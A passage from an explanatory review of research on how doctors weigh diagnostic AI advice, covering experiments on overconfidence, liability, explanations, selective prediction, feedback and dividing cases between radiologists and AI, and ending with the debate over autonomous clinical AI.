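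To separate the two mistakes, researchers need to know how useful people's own information is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this with lay people who judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. Participants could search the web and saw the right answer after each statement.

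In the first stage, 1,501 participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they did better on some statements and worse on others. When the AI estimated a 50% chance that a statement was true, participants were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

In the second stage, participants judged some statements with the AI's figure and others without it. The researchers used the unaided answers to measure how good participants' own information was, then estimated how much each source influenced the final answers and how much it should have. Participants responded to the AI about as much as an ideal reasoner would, but they responded too strongly to their own information, which accounted for almost all of their under-response to the AI. In the first stage, even among the statements they called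 definitely false, 29% were true.

Participants in the experiment had unusually good reasons to trust the AI. The researchers told them that its probabilities were accurate, checked that they had understood this, and gave them feedback after every answer. Doctors rarely get such assurances or feedback, so underrating the AI may matter more in hospitals than it did in the experiment.

The radiology experiment seems to suggest the opposite, since radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26, a contrast that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky call stark. But the 0.88 applies to a radiologist's first estimate as she stated it, so it would not show whether that estimate was already overconfident. Overconfidence of this kind is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Agarwal and colleagues still found neglect after they corrected the radiologists'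 percentages to match how often findings were present.

Martin (2026) provides some direct evidence on radiologists' confidence in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*. Martin reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists, using the 15 findings for which the AI gave a prediction, and measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and the share of her answers that were right. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points.

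Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with about half a percentage point more improvement. That is small, but it is about as large as the average improvement across all radiologists, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists with similar gaps, the less accurate ones gained more. This pattern had been hard to see before, probably because accurate radiologists also tended to have small gaps, so the two effects partly cancelled out.

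This is only suggestive evidence that overconfidence causes neglect. The gap counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. When Martin used a measure that treats the two as opposites, more confident radiologists did gain less, but the difference could be due to chance. The main result always pointed in the same direction, but in several alternative analyses it could also have been due to chance. Radiologists who know their own limits may also differ from the others in unmeasured ways.

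### Dislike of the source

To find out whether doctors object to advice because it comes from a machine, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only its stated source. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Do as AI say* with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and short case descriptions, with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

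Radiologists rated advice about half a point lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI. By comparison, they rated wrong advice a full point lower than correct advice. The other physicians' ratings did not clearly depend on the label.

Yet the label made no detectable difference to anyone's diagnoses. If radiologists had relied much less on the supposed AI, they would have been right less often when its advice was right and more often when it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues found no clear sign of either, though their estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. Both groups readily followed advice whether it was right or wrong, and 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong.

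The result suggests that surveys are unreliable evidence of neglect. A radiologist may say she has a low opinion of AI advice and still use it as much as advice from a colleague. The result also fits the behaviour of the security professionals described earlier, who gave little weight to advice from both people and algorithms.

Doctors may also fail to notice how good an AI has become. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, had 37 physicians evaluate analyses of clinical cases written by language models and by other doctors. The physicians' opinion of a model rose with its score on standard medical tests, but by less and less as the scores got higher. A doctor may therefore treat an excellent model much like a good one. That would be a mistake if the higher score reflected better diagnoses, but not if it reflected skill at exam questions that matters little with patients.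 Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the limits of such tests, because physicians judge a model's reasoning as well as whether its answer is right.

### Advice that doctors cannot question

A doctor who disagrees with a colleague can ask for their reasons, but many programs that read images give only a number or a mark on the picture. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how radiologists deal with this lack of explanation at a major US hospital, where three departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer and lung cancer and to assess bone age.

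Suppose a radiologist assessing bone age judges from a hand X-ray that a child's bones match those of a typical nine-year-old, but the AI's estimate is eleven. A colleague who disagreed with her could point to the bone that made the difference, and she could look again. If the AI gives only a number, she can't tell whether it detected something she missed or made an error.

If the AI's estimates are usually closer to the truth than hers, then "eleven" is good evidence even without an explanation, although keeping her own answer may feel more careful. But without the AI's reasons, she can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, so she must either give them all the same weight or guess.

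The reasons an AI gives can also mislead doctors. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, the system that cites its sources, doctors were more willing to follow an answer when a citation seemed to support it, whether or not the answer was right.

*Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper on transparency, argues that developers should design medical AI so that doctors can understand how it reached a recommendation and engage with it critically. One reason it gives is that doctors who do this get better at their own work, which would be a benefit even when the explanation did not change the diagnosis.

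### Fear of blame

A doctor's legal risk depends on which mistake she makes. If she dismisses an AI's warning of cancer and the cancer is real, the warning may be used against her in court. If she acts on a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary test, but probably nobody sues. This difference would give her a reason to accept the AI's warnings and ignore its reassurance.

Agarwal and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea, which they call the max rule. A radiologist who follows it reports the higher of her own probability and the AI's. She keeps her estimate of 40% if the AI's is 10%, but raises an estimate of 10% to 40% if that is the AI's estimate.

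The rule cannot explain why radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. It also fit their answers less well than the model in which they underweight the AI and ignore how much its evidence overlaps with their own.

This shows that radiologists had no fixed habit of revising only upwards. It is weaker evidence about liability itself, because they were reading old X-rays and nobody could sue them.

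*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) reports a trial that varied how responsibility was allocated. Liu and Wu analysed results from 96 physicians in an online simulation, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from China's medical licensing exam, saw advice and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could then change any answer that differed from the AI's. One group had full responsibility, and another shared it equally with the AI's developers. In a third, which they call "dynamic", the software brought up responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed.

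| Responsibility | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Not specified (control) | 59% | 15 points |
| Full | 60% | 19 points |
| Equal | 50% | 38 points |
| Dynamic | 72% | 4 points |

Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses more often than those in the other two. Their willingness to switch therefore seems to depend on who is held responsible and when the software displays that information. But more switching did not always improve accuracy. The dynamic group was clearly more accurate than the control group, while the equal group was far too confident and scored lower than the control group, though that difference could be due to chance. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have made physicians less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

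Doctors with full responsibility did about as well as the control group. This does not show that liability is harmless, because doctors in the control group may have assumed they were responsible anyway, as they usually are at work. The comparison also does not show whether either group neglected good advice, which depends on how often GPT-5.2 was right when it disagreed with them. The groups were small, and the study involved no real patients or lawsuits.

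### When the doctor knows something the AI does not

A doctor can give an AI's advice full weight and still reach a very different estimate. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients, and an AI that sees only the X-ray puts one patient's chance at 51%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 6. From the patient's history alone, the radiologist would put the chance at 3%. If the history is separate evidence, and if for simplicity she relies on the AI to read the image, her final estimate should be about 16%. To an observer, she would appear to disagree with the AI by 35 points, even though she used its evidence in full.

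Her knowledge can also make the AI's evidence less informative. Suppose the AI flags a pale patch in the lung, and she knows from earlier X-rays that it is a scar that has not changed for five years. The AI would have flagged the scar whether or not the patient had a new disease, so the flag is almost no evidence of one, and she should ignore it.

This probably doesn't explain all of the neglect in the radiology experiment. If radiologists held back because they had the patient's history, they should have moved less towards the AI when they had the history than when they saw only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference. The history improved radiologists' accuracy only slightly, so it may have given them a good reason to hold back in too few cases for the difference to show. But they moved only part of the way to the AI even when they had only the X-ray, which the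 AI had also examined.

### When the AI is worse than its published score

Testers measure an AI's accuracy on patients they choose, who may differ from a doctor's own patients. Children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease), for example, break bones easily. Repeated fractures and healing leave their bones looking unusual, which makes new fractures hard to spot.

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a commercial AI on 336 images from 48 children with fragile bones. Its makers had not trained it specifically for such bones. Seven radiologists read the images without the AI, then again with it at least eight weeks later. Two senior children's radiologists, who knew why each X-ray had been taken and could see any earlier ones, decided together where the fractures were.

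The AI was right on 74.8% of examinations, compared with 83.4% for the average radiologist. An earlier study had found it 90.1% accurate in adults. The table shows how the drop in accuracy affects the value of its advice, using likelihood ratios calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

| | Adults, earlier study | Brittle bones, per examination | Brittle bones, per image |
|---|---|---|---|
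| Sensitivity | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Specificity | 93% | 57% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 12 | 2 | 5 |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Examinations averaged about three images, and a false alarm on any of them counted against the AI, which is partly why the figures in the middle column look so bad. But by either count, a flag is much weaker evidence of a fracture than it is in adults. A doctor who thought a fracture 20% likely should raise her estimate to 33% after a flag with a likelihood ratio of 2, but she would raise it to 75% if she trusted the adult figures.

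Someone who judged that second doctor by the adult figures would conclude that she had severely neglected the AI's advice, even though she had made no mistake. She used a ratio of 2 instead of the published 12, which gives a weight (*b*) of 0.28, almost the same as the 0.26 estimated for the radiologists who read chest X-rays. Her reason for discounting the advice doesn't apply to those radiologists, because the researchers calculated the value of the AI's evidence from the same patients whose X-rays the radiologists read.

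Pauling and colleagues also counted 86 fracture readings on which at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI before seeing its output. The radiologists were right in 76 of them. The AI had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 and raised a false alarm in the other 24.

This is good evidence that doctors can be right to overrule an AI, but it overstates how well an individual doctor would do. Five specialists who independently agree are more likely to be right than any one of them, and a radiologist who overrules the AI at work does so without that agreement. The readings were also judged against the opinion of two more radiologists in the same specialty, who may share the readers' habits. But the seven readers had no patient history or earlier images, so their advantage over the AI came from reading these bones better.

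The AI's advice still deserved some weight. With its help, the radiologists' accuracy rose to 90.7%, well above what they or the AI achieved alone. The average radiologist changed her verdict on 50 of the 336 images. She moved towards the AI on 37 images, and 31 of those changes were correct. She moved away from it on 13, and only about half of those changes were correct. No comparison group read the images twice without AI, but if practice alone explained the improvement, the changes away from the AI should have been correct more than half the time.

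Most of the benefit came from fewer false alarms. On average, the radiologists wrongly reported a fracture on 32 images without the AI and on 14 with it. They also missed a few more fractures with the AI, 47 of 206 instead of 41. So a less accurate AI can still be useful to a doctor if it tends to make different mistakes.

### When one error costs more than the other

An AI that gives a verdict has to apply a probability threshold, and the doctor may have good reason to use a different one. Suppose the AI reports "no fracture" whenever it estimates the chance of a fracture at below 50%, and its estimate for one child is 15%. A doctor who considers a missed fracture ten times as bad as a needless follow-up should act on any chance above one in eleven, or about 9%, so she orders another X-ray. The records show that she overruled the AI, even though she agrees with its estimate.

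Pauling and colleagues suggest that their radiologists reported too many fractures because missing one seems especially serious in children whose bones break so easily. The radiologists who read chest X-rays showed the same tendency less strongly, treating a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm.

The harm an error could cause can justify a doctor's decision, but not a mistaken probability. If the evidence supports a 70% chance of disease, the harm of a missed diagnosis doesn't justify writing down 35%. To distinguish a mistaken probability from a decision shaped by possible harms, researchers have to ask for both a probability and a decision, as the chest X-ray experiment did.

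### How to tell justified discounting from error

A count of how often doctors overrule an AI settles nothing, because every one of the good reasons above also produces disagreement. A more useful check comes from the theory behind the fact-checking experiment. Suppose an AI puts the chance of a finding at *x*, and its probabilities are accurate. Anyone who simply follows it will then be right at this rate:

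*accuracy from following the AI = the larger of x and 1 − x*

An ideal reasoner who sees the AI's figure and has information of her own can never do worse, on average, than she would by following that figure alone. So researchers can group cases by the AI's output and compare the doctors' accuracy with the accuracy of following the AI. If the AI gives a probability of 90% in 100 cases, following it gets about 90 right. If doctors who saw that figure got only 84 right, departing from it led to about six more errors, whatever they knew about the patients.

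Researchers can apply this test without knowing what the doctors were thinking or had read in the notes. The lay fact-checkers failed it whenever the AI was fairly confident. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar failure among radiologists when the AI's estimated chance of a finding was below 20%. In those cases, the AI's help brought the radiologists closer to the specialists' view, but the AI alone was closer still. The radiologists' knowledge of the patient can't justify this result, because a doctor who used such knowledge well would have beaten the AI.

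The test has limits too. The AI's probabilities must be accurate for the patients in question, which means checking them locally, as the fracture study shows. If one kind of error is worse than the other, researchers have to weigh errors by severity instead of counting right answers. Doctors can waste good evidence and still pass, because they only need to match the AI. When doctors fail, the test doesn't identify the cause, which could be overconfidence, double counting or distrust.

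The selective labels problem makes the test hard to apply outside an experiment. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, radiologists sometimes diagnosed a blood clot in the lungs when the AI had found none. Among such patients who were scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The AI may have been right the first time, or treatment may have dissolved a real clot before the second scan.

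The same records also provide cruder evidence that doesn't depend on knowing the correct answers. Female radiologists were 6 percentage points less likely than male radiologists to override the AI. If the two groups saw similar patients and were equally skilled, they had the same good reasons to disagree with it, so at least one group overrode it too often or too rarely.

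## Whether better workflows or a division of cases recovers the lost accuracy

Doctors who use an accurate AI often do worse than the AI alone, and so do people in other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

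*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. People who always gave the AI's advice the same modest weight would produce this pattern, because that weight is about right when the person is the better judge and much too low when the AI is.

Luck may explain part of the shortfall. In a small experiment, chance usually inflates the better of two scores a little, which makes it harder for the pair to match. But luck is unlikely to explain a gap of half a standard deviation. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23, and that the losses came in decision tasks, which include diagnosis, while pairs gained when they created content.

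The same three researchers repeated the exercise in October 2026 with *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents gathered 420 mostly newer papers, all on generative AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52). The shortfall is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The same pattern seems to hold in medicine. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a 2025 analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that teams beat both the clinician and the AI less often than expected.

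Hospitals could try to recover the lost accuracy by changing how doctors and AI exchange opinions, or by giving some cases to the AI and others to the doctor.

### Who answers first, and what the AI explains

Doctors may cling to their own diagnosis if they answer before seeing the AI's advice, and may never form one if they see the advice first. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, tested both orders. In it, 153 primary care physicians listed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin conditions, and 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanoma. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

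The table shows how the AI changed the lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What they saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations increased adoption of correct advice but reduced resistance to wrong advice. Written explanations had the largest effect on both, and they still improved overall accuracy because the AI was right on 10 of every 12 images. Based on these figures, written explanations lead to better accuracy than a prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

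Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the physicians, by contrast, did best when shown only the AI's prediction and gained least from written explanations. Wrong advice did not lower their accuracy, which the researchers describe as resilience. But without the AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change.

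The physicians also left a lot of correct advice unused. The researchers had picked the cases so that the AI was right in about 79% of them. With its help, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases and somewhere in their list of three in about 60%. So in at least about one case in five, the AI named the right condition and the physician left it off the list, though adding it would have had little downside. The physicians could not have known how accurate the AI was on these cases, so their caution may have been reasonable, but it led them to miss many correct diagnoses.

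Both groups did worse on the cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before answering. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred to the AI most when they read a written explanation before giving their own answer. Answering first therefore seems to make people more resistant to the AI's advice.

It may also lower adoption. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who read GPT-4's analysis before answering did better on the decisions that matter most to patients. Liu and colleagues' analysis of clinical studies also favoured having clinicians consider the AI's output alongside their own assessment, rather than handing the case from one to the other. Zewe reports that the dermatology researchers suggest having users commit to a hypothesis before showing them other possibilities. That protects right answers, but it could also make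 doctors slower to accept corrections, which would do more harm the more accurate the AI is.

Software can also point out where the doctor and the AI disagree. Everett and colleagues' second-opinion group got a table of disagreements, and members of Liu and Wu's most accurate group got a reminder about responsibility whenever their diagnosis differed from the AI's. Both groups improved, but a total score doesn't distinguish accepting more good advice from rejecting more bad advice.

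### Withholding predictions that might mislead

If wrong predictions mislead doctors, the software could hide the ones most likely to be wrong. Computer scientists call this selective prediction. They have mostly tested it in simulations that assume a doctor who gets no prediction will decide as she would have without any AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 US clinicians. As in their earlier experiment with biased models, the patients were struggling to breathe because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The clinicians decided which of three treatments to give, first in three cases without AI and then in six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced potentially harmful predictions with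 the message "the model defers to you".

The table covers only the conditions for which the software had marked its own prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. A missed treatment may be the worse mistake for patients like these, since delaying antibiotics for pneumonia can be dangerous.

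Clinicians may have taken a missing AI prediction as evidence that the patient didn't have the condition. If the software rates heart failure as likely and lung disease as unlikely, but gives no prediction for pneumonia, the clinician's attention goes to heart failure and pneumonia is easy to forget. Everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction was not evidence either way, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the mistake.

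When the software withheld a prediction, clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work missed treatments 2 percentage points more often than they did without AI, compared with 13 points more often for the others. This suggests that people can learn to handle withheld predictions, but the comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. Tiredness may also explain some of the missed treatments, because the cases without AI always came first.

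Withholding predictions removes wrong advice without making anyone better at resisting it, and it removes some correct advice too. About 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A hospital's software would probably do worse, because Jabbour and colleagues decided which predictions to withhold using the patients' known diagnoses, which a hospital wouldn't have yet.

### Feedback

Doctors who learn which cases an AI gets wrong could in principle accept more of its good advice and less of its bad advice, but most experiments give them no chance to learn this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases in which participants never learned the right answers. Only ten papers included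 conditions with feedback.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI pairs performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both, they performed 0.30 better, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Explanations may help only people who have had a chance to learn when such explanations accompany wrong answers. This could also be why dermatologists in the CORA experiment abandoned correct answers when a citation merely looked relevant.

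None of the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so studies that offered it may differ from the others in other ways. In three studies with records of each case, Berger and colleagues also found that people gradually aligned with a better AI if they had informative signals to learn from. They do not report adoption and resistance separately.

Feedback is much harder to give in a hospital, where a radiologist who dismisses an AI flag often never finds out whether the flag was right (the selective labels problem). Practice sets of old cases with known answers would provide that feedback, but teaching alone may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still scored worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors.

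### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

Delegation avoids the exchange altogether for many cases. Nobody can reject the AI's correct answer if it decides alone, and it can't mislead a doctor who never sees its output. Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray data to work out which cases should go to the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the AI. The method has four steps:

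1. For each level of the AI's prediction, they estimate how often each option leads to a wrong decision about follow-up. A missed finding counts as 1 and a needless follow-up as 0.5, which matches the median radiologist's own choices. The average is the decision loss.
2. They turn this loss into money by multiplying it by the dollar cost of a missed finding. Nobody knows that cost, so they repeat the analysis for a wide range of values.
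3. They add $10 for the radiologist's time, whether or not she sees the AI's prediction. The AI alone costs nothing.
4. They assign the case to whichever option has the lowest total.

*total cost = cost of a missed finding × decision loss + cost of the radiologist's time*

Take an X-ray for which the AI's prediction is 40%, with invented losses.

| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
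|---|---|---|---|
| Decision loss | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Total if a missed finding costs $100 | $30 | $32 | $35 |
| Total if a missed finding costs $1,000 | $300 | $230 | $260 |

The radiologist's better judgement isn't worth her time at $100, so the AI handles the case alone. At $1,000, her judgement is worth the time, and she should read the X-ray without the AI because its uncertain prediction would make her less accurate.

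For airspace opacity, which Agarwal and colleagues discuss in detail, the AI should decide almost every case if missing it costs less than $100. Above that, the best division of cases depends on how well radiologists use the AI. If they were ideal reasoners, the share of cases going to radiologist and AI together would climb steeply as that cost rose. Even at $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, but only because an ideal reasoner would make the same decision in those cases, so her time would be wasted.

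Real radiologists take part in only about 51% of cases, however heavily missed findings are weighted, and in most of those they do not see the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction helps them when it is close to zero, but the AI alone does even better in those cases and costs nothing. When the prediction is in the middle of the range, seeing it makes radiologists perform worse. There are therefore few cases in which radiologists and the AI should work together.

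The division of cases that minimises wrong decisions would lead to fewer of them than having radiologists read every case unaided, and would save $4.90 of the roughly $10 in radiologist time per case. These results come directly from the radiologists' decisions and do not rely on the equation used to estimate how much weight they gave the AI's evidence and their own. The results do depend on the diagnostic standard, and the AI should probably be given fewer cases if the participants' consensus were the better standard.

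The analysis treats one finding at a time, but a radiologist who still has to check the same X-ray for a collapsed lung saves little time when the AI rules out an opacity. It also assumes that she would read her share of the cases as she read the random mix in the experiment. In a hospital, she would soon realise that she was getting the cases where the AI's predictions were uncertain. This probably affects how a clinician reads a case, since clinicians in the selective prediction study rated cases as slightly harder and missed more treatments when the software withheld a prediction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a new division of work could change what radiologists expect, and leave the question to later research.

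An earlier simulation, *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, has the same weakness. Eight of nine physicians would have read chest X-rays more accurately under a strategy that combined the AI's readings with theirs, but the improvement was statistically clear for only three. As Jabbour and colleagues note, the simulation combined answers that the physicians and the AI gave separately, so it can't show how a physician would react to the arrangement.

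### Separate roles, or no doctor at all

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the chest X-ray experiment, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for such a division in an editorial in *Radiology*. Rajpurkar says medicine is "stuck between distrust and dependence". The editorial calls for a clear separation of roles, according to RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society that publishes the journal.

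Rajpurkar has also proposed a specific way to divide cases, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI reads the cases it is confident about, and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. The split between AI and clinicians follows closely from the delegation analysis. Showing clinicians the output only when they are unsure has weaker support, because the AI's apparent benefit to unsure radiologists may be partly due to chance and because doctors would have to recognize when they are unsure.

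Emanuel and colleagues go much further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that AI alone will probably give better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work alone by 2030.

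They first argue that AI already rivals or beats doctors at these tasks. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes the evidence, including a test in which OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they were tested on. They then cite the 2024 meta-analysis and the review of 52 clinical studies to argue that, once AI is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who checks its work will make the results worse.

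The second step is plausible for very accurate AI. The table shows the result for 1,000 cases, assuming a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and overrules 1% of its right answers.

| AI accuracy | Errors she corrects | Errors she adds | Effect on total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 9 | 41 fewer |
| 98% | 10 | 10 | None |
| 99% | 5 | 10 | 5 more |
| 99.9% | 0 or 1 | 10 | About 9 more |

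She is equally careful in every row, but as the AI improves, she goes from preventing many errors to causing some, because she has fewer errors to find and more right answers to overrule by mistake. If she wrongly overruled only 0.1% of the right answers, she would remain useful until the AI's accuracy reached 99.8%. So the argument depends on how well doctors can tell the AI's errors from its right answers, and on how accurate the AI is with real patients. On cases as hard as those in the o3 test, the AI gets 40 of every 100 wrong, though doctors who solve only 16% of such cases themselves may not catch many of those errors.

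The meta-analysis also shows only that pairs did worse than a stronger AI on average, under the arrangements that researchers happened to test, which does not rule out that some arrangements could work. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who read GPT-4's analysis first did not score significantly differently from GPT-4 itself.

### Accountability, lost skills and the missing evidence

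The American Medical Association insists that a doctor must stay involved. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test. This is a fair point about care in general, but it doesn't settle who should check an X-ray for an opacity. A hospital could let the AI do that and still have a doctor explain the result and discuss next steps.

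Liability is the harder problem. If a doctor signs off on a wrong diagnosis, the patient knows whom to hold responsible, but the law is mostly unsettled for an AI working alone. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel conceding that regulation, liability and payment all need answers before such systems spread, and that "none of them are set up". In a separate essay, Emanuel, Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter propose licensing autonomous clinical AI much as states license doctors, Axios reports. A licence would establish which systems may practise, but somebody would still have to pay for their mistakes. A doctor's signature, though, doesn't protect the patient if the doctor can't tell when the AI is wrong.

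Both sides cite the loss of skills. Emanuel and colleagues expect doctors who lean on AI to get worse at diagnosis, and point to endoscopists who have used AI during colonoscopies. They think this widens the gap between doctors and AI. But it is also a reason to keep doctors in practice, and Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need people who can work without AI during a power failure or a cyberattack. Delegation might preserve more skill than assistance, since radiologists would read their share of the X-rays without AI. But it would also take away most of the straightforward X-rays, which trainees may need to learn what normal looks like.

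The most damaging objection is that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Southwick reports that Topol, who favours separating the roles, said the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven". The physician Sumant Ranji adds, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that doing better on measurable steps, such as choosing tests or following guidelines, doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. He cites the later trial in Kenyan clinics as an example, but that trial tested clinicians with AI, so it is weak evidence of what AI would achieve alone.

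The researcher Adam Rodman told Narang (2026) that language models' diagnostic performance holds up on real clinical data, not only on vignettes, but that this does not mean deploying them improves care. Emanuel and colleagues accept that AI needs more testing in clinics, and say a lack of rules on liability and payment is holding it back. Two of the four, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have a financial interest in the outcome. Vinod has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual clinic that Neal runs.

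*Beyond autonomy* argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. It cites a Stanford study in which a system built from the best individual AI agents was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a rival arrangement. This is a good reason to test a whole system, including a team of a good doctor and a good AI, instead of adding up the scores of its parts.
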